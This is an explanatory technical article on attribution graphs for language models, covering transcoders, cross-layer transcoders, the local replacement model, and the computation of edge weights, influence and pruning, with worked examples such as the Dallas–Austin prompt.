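# Attribution graphs and what they show about one prompt and about a model's general circuits

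## Transformers, features and transcoders

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, many of them specific enough that a person can name what they respond to. Its edges show how strongly each piece raised or lowered the activity of others. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from the computation inside it. Anthropic published two papers on the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

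In one case, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt has a route from Dallas to Texas and then, combined with the word "capital", to Austin. A second route skips Texas. To check the first route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas units inside Haiku and switched on the California units found on a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

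There is decent evidence that Haiku went through Texas on this sentence, but one graph can't establish how it completes sentences of this kind in general. It may go through the state for every American city, or it may do so only for some cities or only for this wording, and rely on a memorised shortcut elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond the examples but say they cannot guarantee it. They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes the graphs as "execution traces". A graph of how a model computes 57 + 39 does not directly show how it computes x + y for other numbers.

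How far such a trace generalises depends partly on what its nodes and edges represent, and understanding that requires knowing how a transformer works.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then updates the vector at each position through a series of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $\ell$ at token position $t$ as two additions (a normalisation step, which rescales the vector, is left out here):

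$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(\ell,h)}$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)}\big)$$

The plus signs mean that each sublayer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far, so layer 20 can still use what layer 3 added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that components "read from" it and "write to" it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

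An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Because the function is nonlinear, a neuron's response to two inputs together is generally not the sum of its responses to each alone.

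Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through many heads in parallel. A head has two largely independent parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") computes the attention pattern: a set of weights that fix how much the head draws from each position. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from a position once it draws from it. Written out, head $h$ adds to position $t$ the vector

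$$\sum_{s \le t} a^{h}_{s \to t}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, x_s ,$$

where $a^{h}_{s \to t}$ is the attention weight from the QK part and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is a fixed matrix. Programmers usually implement this differently, by joining the results of all heads and multiplying once, but as McCormick (2025) explains, the two versions are mathematically equivalent, and the output matrix is easier to understand as belonging to the values. The split is useful because the OV part is linear. Once the attention weights are known, everything a head does is to multiply by fixed matrices and add. The builders of attribution graphs exploit this by taking the attention pattern on the prompt as given.

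### Circuits, and the trouble with neurons

The word "circuit" entered this field through work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons or, more generally, directions (linear combinations of the neurons in a layer), and its edges are the network's own weights between them. In the vision model InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curves at a given orientation and looked at the weights feeding into them from simpler curve detectors one layer down. The positive weights lay along the shape of the curve, and the weights from detectors of the opposite orientation were negative. They could work out the curve-detection procedure from the weights, and when they used it to set all the weights of a fresh copy by hand, the copy behaved much like the original.

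A circuit in this sense is a statement about the network, since the weights are the same for every image. The usage has since loosened. Ameisen and colleagues observe that people now often apply the word to any subgraph of network components whose edges come from some kind of attribution or intervention. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the aim of circuit analysis as finding the subgraph responsible for most of a model's behaviour on a given task. Unlike a weight, an attribution depends on the input it was computed on, so the looser sense of "circuit" leaves open the same question as the Dallas example. Ameisen and colleagues see the field's goal as a set of interpretable units joined by globally valid edges, and they describe what they offer as only "locally valid".

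The main obstacle to doing for language models what Olah and colleagues did for curves has been that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. They had already found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic, and they checked that this one wasn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. The difficulty multiplies when these neurons connect to each other. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

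The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads them over shared neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer contains a dedicated car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data. The networks benefit from superposition when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is present only rarely. They can then represent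 more concepts than they have dimensions, although the nonlinearity has to filter out some crosstalk.

If this is right, single neurons are poor units for a circuit in a language model, and most researchers held that view for years. Ameisen and colleagues accept that graphs built on raw neurons would still give useful insights. The alternative to using neurons is to train a second, wider network to separate the packed concepts.

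### Why a transcoder suits tracing better than a sparse autoencoder

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It expands an activation vector from the model into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them nonzero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, a unit of a trained sparse dictionary that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can name. A feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates on an input, and the decoder vector, scaled by that activation, is what the feature adds to the output. This definition of a feature is narrower than the "direction" of 2020, because it refers to a product of training the dictionary, which may or may not match the model's own units. Lindsey and colleagues admit that what exactly a feature is "remains fuzzy".

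SAEs decompose what the model represents at some point. Tracing a circuit requires something else, namely how the representation at one point gives rise to the representation at a later one, and between the two there is usually an MLP. Suppose that a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and one after it. Let $z$ be the activation of a feature before the MLP, $z'$ that of a feature after it, and $y$ the activity of the MLP in between. A standard estimate of how much the first contributed to the second is

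$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor is the problem, because an SAE feature typically involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so $\partial y / \partial z$ changes with the rest of the input. An estimate made on one input may therefore not hold for another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some feature after the MLP on one input. Measuring this on a single input doesn't show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether there are inputs on which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one isn't.

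A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP's computation. It has the same form as an SAE and differs only in its training target: where an SAE has to reproduce its own input, a transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues use

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to minimise $\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$, a squared error plus a penalty on total activation. (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone.)

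Now the step from one feature to another is simple. When feature $i$ is active, it adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $z_i$. The vector stays there. Feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector, so the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token position is

$$z_i \,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big).$$

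Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The term in brackets is a fixed number, computable from the trained weights without running the model, much like the weighted edges of the original definition. It covers only the direct path from feature $i$ to feature $j$. Feature $i$ may also affect $j$ through attention heads or other features, and feature $j$ applies a nonlinearity to the sum of its inputs.

Transcoder features appear to be about as meaningful as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They shuffled the features and judged each one without knowing where it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's, and no pattern in 1 and 4 respectively, differences too small to favor either method with samples of this size. The main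 drawback of a transcoder is that it stands in for a computation and may get the right output by different steps than the model does, whereas an SAE describes activity that the model actually has.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The simplest way to cover a whole model is to train one transcoder for each MLP. In these per-layer transcoders (PLTs), a feature that reads at layer 5 writes only to the MLP output of layer 5. Ameisen and colleagues instead built their graphs on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

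In their notation, $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there, and $a^{\ell}$ the activations of the CLT's features at that layer. The encoder is

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and passes larger values through unchanged. The reconstruction of an MLP's output then adds up the contributions of features from all layers up to and including its own:

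$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Keep only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ and the result is a set of PLTs. Training minimises two quantities together, the squared error over all $L$ layers and a sparsity penalty over all $N$ features in each layer:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

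Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher chooses. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly on, the penalty hardly grows any further. The sum is therefore roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Multiplying by the decoder's norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate, which would not make anything sparser. A CLT tends to merge repeated features because a single feature that writes to ten layers adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, whereas ten PLT features doing the same job under the same penalty could add ten times as much.

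Repetition of this kind is common. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so the model has to amplify a piece of information repeatedly to keep it noticeable, and PLTs learn a separate feature for each round. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph of Ameisen and colleagues contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph collapses them into features at layer 1. In the whole graph for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter chains are easier to read and break less often, because if a PLT lacks the right feature at one step of a long chain, the trace stops there. On a prompt from a patent document, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the input tokens with the CLT, compared with 37% with PLTs. These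 figures come from single prompts, but averages over a test set of 260 also favor the CLT.

CLTs are bigger than PLTs, though, because each layer needs a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer. A model with 16 layers therefore requires 136 decoder matrices for a CLT and 16 for PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues still found that CLTs did as well as PLTs or better for the same training compute, because they need fewer features in total. In a multi-lab review, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal parameter counts and also found CLTs better, though not dramatically. Academic groups can now train CLTs too. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips.

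The harder objection to CLTs is that they merge steps the original model may perform separately. If the model amplifies Copenhagen in seven steps, a graph that shows one step is simpler than the computation it depicts. In the same PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the CLT graph does not show this.

Even a large CLT misses part of what the MLPs do. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Neither kind of transcoder replaces attention or normalisation, which are also nonlinear.

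## How the forward pass is made linear for one prompt

The simplest way to use a trained CLT is to run the model with the CLT's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs. During a forward pass (one run from the prompt to the logits) of this replacement model, attention and normalisation work as before.

This model doesn't always predict the same token as the original, so researchers can't simply study it instead. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest CLT for their 18-layer research model (10 million features), the two agreed on the most likely next token for only 50% of the test prompts. To filter out "boring" tokens, the test included only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. But on any prompt where the two models disagree, a graph of the replacement model would explain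 a prediction that the original didn't make.

Part of the problem is that errors compound. If the CLT gets the first MLP's output slightly wrong, the second layer receives a residual stream that the original model would not have produced, and the CLT adds another error there. The CLT was trained only on the original model's activations, so the further the stream drifts, the less its inputs resemble its training data. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates reconstruction (how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's) from replacement (how closely the whole modified model matches the original), and shows that better reconstruction does not always mean better replacement. In its tests, the transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two neuron-based alternatives, but the transcoders distorted the model's output probabilities substantially more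 than any neuron-based version did.

### Making the match exact

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues give up on a replacement that works for every input and build one for a single prompt, the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Then they make three changes:

1. The CLT takes the place of the MLPs, as in the ordinary replacement model.
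2. At every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, they add back the error that the CLT made there, $\varepsilon^{\ell}_{c} = y^{\ell}_{c} - \hat{y}^{\ell}_{c}$, where $y$ is the true MLP output and $\hat{y}$ the CLT's reconstruction.
3. The attention patterns and normalisation denominators keep their stored values, whatever happens in the rest of the model.

The resulting model matches the original on this prompt. Both models start from the same embeddings and use the same attention patterns and denominators, so the first attention layer produces the same output in both. The CLT's first-layer features therefore receive the exact input on which the stored error was computed. Adding that error to the reconstruction gives the true MLP output, so the second layer receives the same residual stream as in the original. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits. Errors no longer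 compound, because each layer's error is corrected before the next layer runs.

Since the match holds by construction, it doesn't measure how good the CLT is. A CLT that always output zero would match just as exactly, because the error terms would supply every MLP's entire output. An exact match also doesn't mean that the two models reach the answer by the same mechanism. Researchers have to test that by perturbing both models.

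The error terms alone would be enough for the match, because if the residual stream is the same at every layer, the attention patterns and denominators are the same too, whether or not they are frozen. The purpose of freezing them is to make the effect of one feature on another linear. In an ordinary forward pass, strengthening a feature at one position changes both what an attention head copies from that position and how much the head attends to it. The second effect isn't linear, because it depends on a product of two stream vectors and a softmax (the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1). Holding the pattern fixed leaves only the linear copying, but it also means the graph cannot show why the head attended where it did.

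Normalisation works similarly. The common LayerNorm operation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is already linear, but the division isn't, because the divisor depends on the vector. Once the divisor is a stored number, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by a constant.

On a real computer, the local replacement model matches the original only up to rounding error. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that they ran in four steps, and measured the discrepancy on 512 prompts. They used the local replacement model at one step and the original at the other three, then compared the final internal representation of the image with the one produced by the original model alone. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction,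 was 0.985 when they replaced the first step and 1.0000 when they replaced the last. They attributed the difference to tiny rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, which the later steps can amplify.

### The four kinds of node

Ameisen and colleagues describe the local replacement model as a very large neural network that spans all token positions. Its neurons are the active features, its weights are the linear connections between them, and the error terms act as biases. The attribution graph is a diagram of this network on the prompt and has four kinds of node.

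| Node | What it represents | How many there are | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The embedding vector of a prompt token | One per token | Outgoing only |
| Feature | A CLT feature that is active at a given position | One per active feature and position | Incoming and outgoing |
| Error | The part of an MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct | One per MLP layer and position | Outgoing only |
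| Output | The logit of a candidate next token | Enough to cover 95% of the probability, at most 10 | Incoming only |

A feature has one node for each position where it is active, so an inactive feature has none. Fewer than three output nodes covered 95% of the probability in the cases Ameisen and colleagues studied.

In one of those cases, the 18-layer model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" appear at the positions of those words. They have positive edges to features at the last position that promote a D, an A or a G in the right place in the acronym, which have edges to features that promote the whole token "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to the output, which represent effects that pass through attention without going through another MLP.

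Error nodes can be prominent in such a graph. For one feature that promotes "DA", the two strongest inputs are features for "Digital" and "Analytics", and the third strongest is an error node from layer 12. The graph shows how much that error contributed but not where it came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

### The weight of an edge

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ should give the direct effect of $s$ on the input of $t$, the effect that doesn't pass through any other feature. The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and the target is at a later layer $\ell_t$ and the same or a later position $c_t$.

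The source writes its decoder vectors $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$, one for each layer $\ell$, scaled by its activation $a_s$, and the target reads the stream with its encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$. In between, attention heads may copy what the source wrote to other positions, and frozen normalisation rescales it. All of these steps are linear, so a single matrix describes them together. Ameisen and colleagues write it as $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ and obtain

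$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The sum stops before $\ell_t$ because the target reads the stream before the MLP of its own layer has written anything.

The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each entry of one vector per unit of change in each entry of another. The triangle distinguishes it from the model's ordinary Jacobian. Before differentiating, the software applies a "stop-gradient" to the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs, so that it treats them as constants. For the first two, this is the freezing described above. The MLP outputs have to be constants because any effect that passes through an intermediate MLP is already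 counted in the edges of that layer's features, and including it in the direct edge would count it twice.

If $s$ and $t$ are at the same position, with no attention or normalisation between them, $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the identity matrix. For a per-layer transcoder, the formula then reduces to the product used by Dunefsky and colleagues. They had already built graphs with this method, as had Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. The version with cross-layer decoders extends the method.

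The other edges follow the same pattern with different vectors at the two ends. An embedding node contributes its embedding vector, and an error node contributes its error vector. Neither has a separate activation, because the vector already includes the size of the contribution. For an output node, the vector that the model uses to compute that token's logit replaces the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first subtract the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. This removes effects that raise every logit by the same amount and so don't change the probabilities.

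### Paths through the original model

The Jacobian can look opaque, but it is a sum over routes that a signal can take. Between the source and the target, a signal passes through the layers one at a time. At each layer it can stay where it is in the residual stream, which multiplies it by the identity, or an attention head $h$ can carry it from position $c$ to position $c'$, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's output-value matrix, $a^{h}_{c \to c'}\,OV_h$. A path $p$ is a sequence of such steps, and its overall effect $\pi_p$ is the product of the matrices along the way. Leaving out the frozen normalisation factors, which only rescale, Ameisen and colleagues write

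$$J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell_s \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \prod_i \pi_i ,$$

where the sum runs over all paths that start at the source's layer and position and end at the target's.

Suppose a signal has to get from the first token to the second within two layers, in a model with one attention head per layer. Either layer's head can move the signal, which gives two paths if the signal bypasses the head in the other layer. Heads can also attend to their own position, so the other layer's head can instead copy the signal in place, which gives two more. With 16 heads per layer there are 544 paths, 32 with one attention step and 512 with two. Over a dozen layers there are too many paths to list, but differentiation adds them all up without listing them.

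In the expansion, the edge depends on the prompt through the source's activation, the attention weights along each path and the normalisation factors, which all come from this one forward pass. The decoder vectors, the encoder vector and the OV matrices are fixed weights of the CLT and the model. A strong edge from a "Digital" feature to a feature that promotes D therefore reflects both the fixed weights and where the heads attended on this prompt. On another prompt, both features could be active with almost no edge between them if no head attends from the later position to the earlier one.

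### Adding up the inputs

A feature's pre-activation, $h_t$, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, before the threshold is applied. In the local replacement model, that stream is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, each carried forward by linear steps. Taking the dot product of a sum gives the sum of the dot products, and each of these is an edge weight. So

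$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t},$$

with the sum running over all sources at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. Nothing is left over, and no source gets credit for something that another source did. This is why a graph of this kind can claim to account fully for each feature's input on the prompt, at least before anyone prunes it. The accounting applies to the local replacement model, though, and some of the sources may be errors.

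The formula assumes that there are no bias terms, and Ameisen and colleagues write their CLT without any. But many transcoders have biases in both the encoder and the decoder, and parts of the original model, such as its attention layers, may also contribute constants. Mazur and colleagues collect all of these in a single number for each target, $b_{\text{eff}}$, so that the edges add up to $h_t - b_{\text{eff}}$. They note that folding the decoder's bias into the error nodes would leave the total unchanged, but they keep the two separate so that an error node contains only what the transcoder failed to capture and can be used to measure the transcoder's quality.

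### What stays nonlinear

The only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is in the features' activation functions, which have thresholds. The model is linear as long as the same features stay active, so if a change in the input pushes a feature across its threshold, the edges no longer predict the effects of that change correctly.

In an invented example, an embedding contributes 3.0 to a feature's input and an error node contributes −0.5. The pre-activation is 2.5, which is above the feature's threshold of 1.0, so the feature activates at 2.5. The feature's weight to the output logit is 0.8, so the edge between them is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0. The embedding also has a direct edge of 1.0 to the logit, and a second error node adds 0.5, so the logit is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3.5.

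Now shrink the embedding to a third of its size and leave the rest alone.

| | Original input | Reduced input, edges read linearly | Reduced input, local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the feature | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Feature's activation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature's contribution to the logit | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Embedding's direct contribution | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
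| Second error node | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 3.5 | 1.23 | 0.83 |

The graph, read as a linear formula, predicts a logit of 1.23. In the local replacement model, the feature's input of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the feature turns off and the logit is 0.83. The formula and the model agree exactly until the embedding is reduced to half its size, where the feature's contribution to the logit drops abruptly from 0.8 to zero.

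Other activation functions also have a boundary where features turn on or off, but in a different place. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B, an open model that takes images and text, and kept only the 48 largest activations in each layer. Under this rule, a feature can turn off because other features' activations have risen above its own, even if its input hasn't changed. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, so it states its linear formula only for the features selected on the given input.

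Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one near a chosen point. For example, the line $9 + 6(x-3)$ approximates $x^2$ well near $x = 3$. At 3.1 it gives 9.6 where the true value is 9.61, but at 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. The prompt corresponds to the chosen point. The local replacement model matches the original model on that prompt, but the two differ more as the input or the activations move away from it.

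The paper describes the comparison as one "in spirit", and it slightly overstates how well the method approximates the original model. A Taylor approximation of this kind matches both the value and the slope at the chosen point, whereas the local replacement model is guaranteed to match only the value. A small change to the original model's activations also shifts its attention patterns, its denominators and the CLT's errors, all of which the local replacement model keeps constant. In the example above, the two error nodes would probably not stay at −0.5 and 0.5 if the embedding shrank, so the original model's logit could differ from 0.83. Even a tiny perturbation may therefore have different effects in the two models.

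### Computing a graph

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so calculating them one pair at a time would take too long. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, is faster. In one backward pass, it calculates how sensitive a single number at the end of a computation is to everything that came before. Here that number is the target node's pre-activation.

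The software places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream and runs a backward pass through the original model, with the stop-gradients in place. This yields a vector for every earlier layer and position. The dot product of that vector with what a source wrote at that layer and position is the weight of the edge from the source to the target. For a CLT feature, the software adds up the dot products for all layers that the feature writes to. One backward pass therefore gives the weights of all edges into one target. The transcoder doesn't have to run at this stage. Mazur and colleagues reuse the stored MLP outputs as constants, which lets them move the transcoders' weights off the GPU.

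Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that some earlier researchers looked for circuits of features by setting each active feature to zero in turn and recording the change in the output. This is accurate but slow, because it takes a forward pass per feature. Others used gradients to get faster but rougher estimates. With the nonlinearities frozen, the gradient gives the direct effect exactly.

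The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, since the algorithm has to compute the incoming edges of each one. This is too much for long prompts, and most of the features matter little anyway, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively. They first compute the edges into the output nodes and use them to estimate which features most influence the output. They put these features in a queue, with the most influential first, and compute the incoming edges of those at the front, reordering the queue as new edges change the estimates. The process stops after a set number of nodes. A feature still in the queue has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and the algorithm treats it like an error node.

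The share of the graph this covers depends on the kind of model. In FLUX.1[schnell], an image occupies 1,024 positions, and a feature can be active at many of them. Mazur and colleagues allow at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on an H100 chip. They collect the contributions from unexplored features in separate "truncation-error" nodes.

The computation is much faster for language models. Hanna and Ameisen computed graphs for five Qwen-3 models, limiting each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. They report that a graph took seconds for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion. They used circuit-tracer, a library published by Hanna and colleagues. Outside researchers work with open models, mostly through this library, because Anthropic did not release Haiku's weights. The library takes a prompt, a model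 and a set of transcoders, then computes, prunes and displays the graph. By default, the graph covers the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they make up 95% of the probability. Users can also change the values of features to see how the output responds.

The limit on features mainly saves memory. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the table of possible edges grows with the square of that number. For 7,500 features, the table has about 56 million entries. The library is also designed for models that fit on a single GPU. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they were trained on, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 (2B) and up to 40 GB for larger models. People without such hardware can trace Gemma-2 (2B) and Qwen-3 (4B) on the website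 Neuronpedia without writing any code.

Their paper covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists transcoders for larger models, including GPT-OSS (20B) and Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. That package comes from a fork of the library (a separately maintained copy of the code), and the Gemma-3 models need a part of the software that the page describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

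As a demonstration, Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 (2B) with a CLT of 2.5 million features and again found Texas features in the graph. When they multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and set the California features from an Oakland prompt to ten times their original values, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. So a second, much smaller model also seems to have an intermediate step for the state on this kind of prompt. The library computes each graph for a single input, and Hanna and colleagues say that how to combine several graphs into one coherent mechanism for a task "is still unknown".

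## How influence is measured and the graph pruned

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that a small part of the graph typically contains most of the significant paths from the prompt to the output, so they prune the rest. Their default settings keep about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, though the exact numbers depend on prompt length.

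To decide which nodes to cut, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence, which adds up the strength of all paths from the node to the output. The node's direct edge to the output would be a poor measure, because many nodes affect the output mostly through other nodes. In the "DAG" graph, for instance, the features for "Analytics" raise the logit mainly through a chain of later features. Pruning by direct edges could remove the start of this chain and leave the end unexplained.

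### From edge weights to influence

The calculation starts with a square matrix of the graph's edge weights, with targets as rows and sources as columns. The software drops the minus signs and divides each row by its sum, so that each target's inputs add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. Embedding and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

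In the invented example from the discussion of thresholds, an embedding contributes 3.0 to a feature and an error node contributes −0.5. The absolute values add up to 3.5, so the shares are 6/7 and 1/7. The output logit receives 2.0 from the feature, 1.0 directly from the embedding and 0.5 from a second error node, which gives shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ gives that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix

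$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The sum is finite because every edge leads to a later layer, so no path can go on forever. The formula on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion. The row of $B$ that belongs to the output logit then contains the influence of every node on it:

| Node | Direct share | Through the feature | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
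| Embedding | 2/7 | 4/7 × 6/7 = 24/49 | 38/49 ≈ 0.78 |
| Feature | 4/7 | none | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| Second error node | 1/7 | none | 7/49 ≈ 0.14 |
| First error node | none | 4/7 × 1/7 = 4/49 | 4/49 ≈ 0.08 |

If the graph has several output nodes, the software averages their rows, weighting each by the probability of its token. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix multiplies $B$ by the column of probabilities instead. With targets in the rows, that would give every node a score of zero, since output nodes don't feed into anything. The weighted average of rows in the main text is the version that works.)

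One can also think of a node's influence as the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from the output passes through it. Each step goes to one of the current node's sources, chosen at random in proportion to its share of the input. Every walk ends at an embedding or error node, because those have no inputs, so their influences add up to 1, as they do in the example. This sum excludes the feature's 4/7 because walks pass through the feature without ending there.

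### Cutting nodes, then edges

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total. In the example, the total is 77/49. The embedding accounts for 49% of that, and the embedding and the feature together account for 86%, so the algorithm prunes both error nodes. The paper's pseudocode stops one node earlier, before the running total passes 80%, and would keep only the embedding here. This one-node difference hardly matters in a graph with thousands of nodes.

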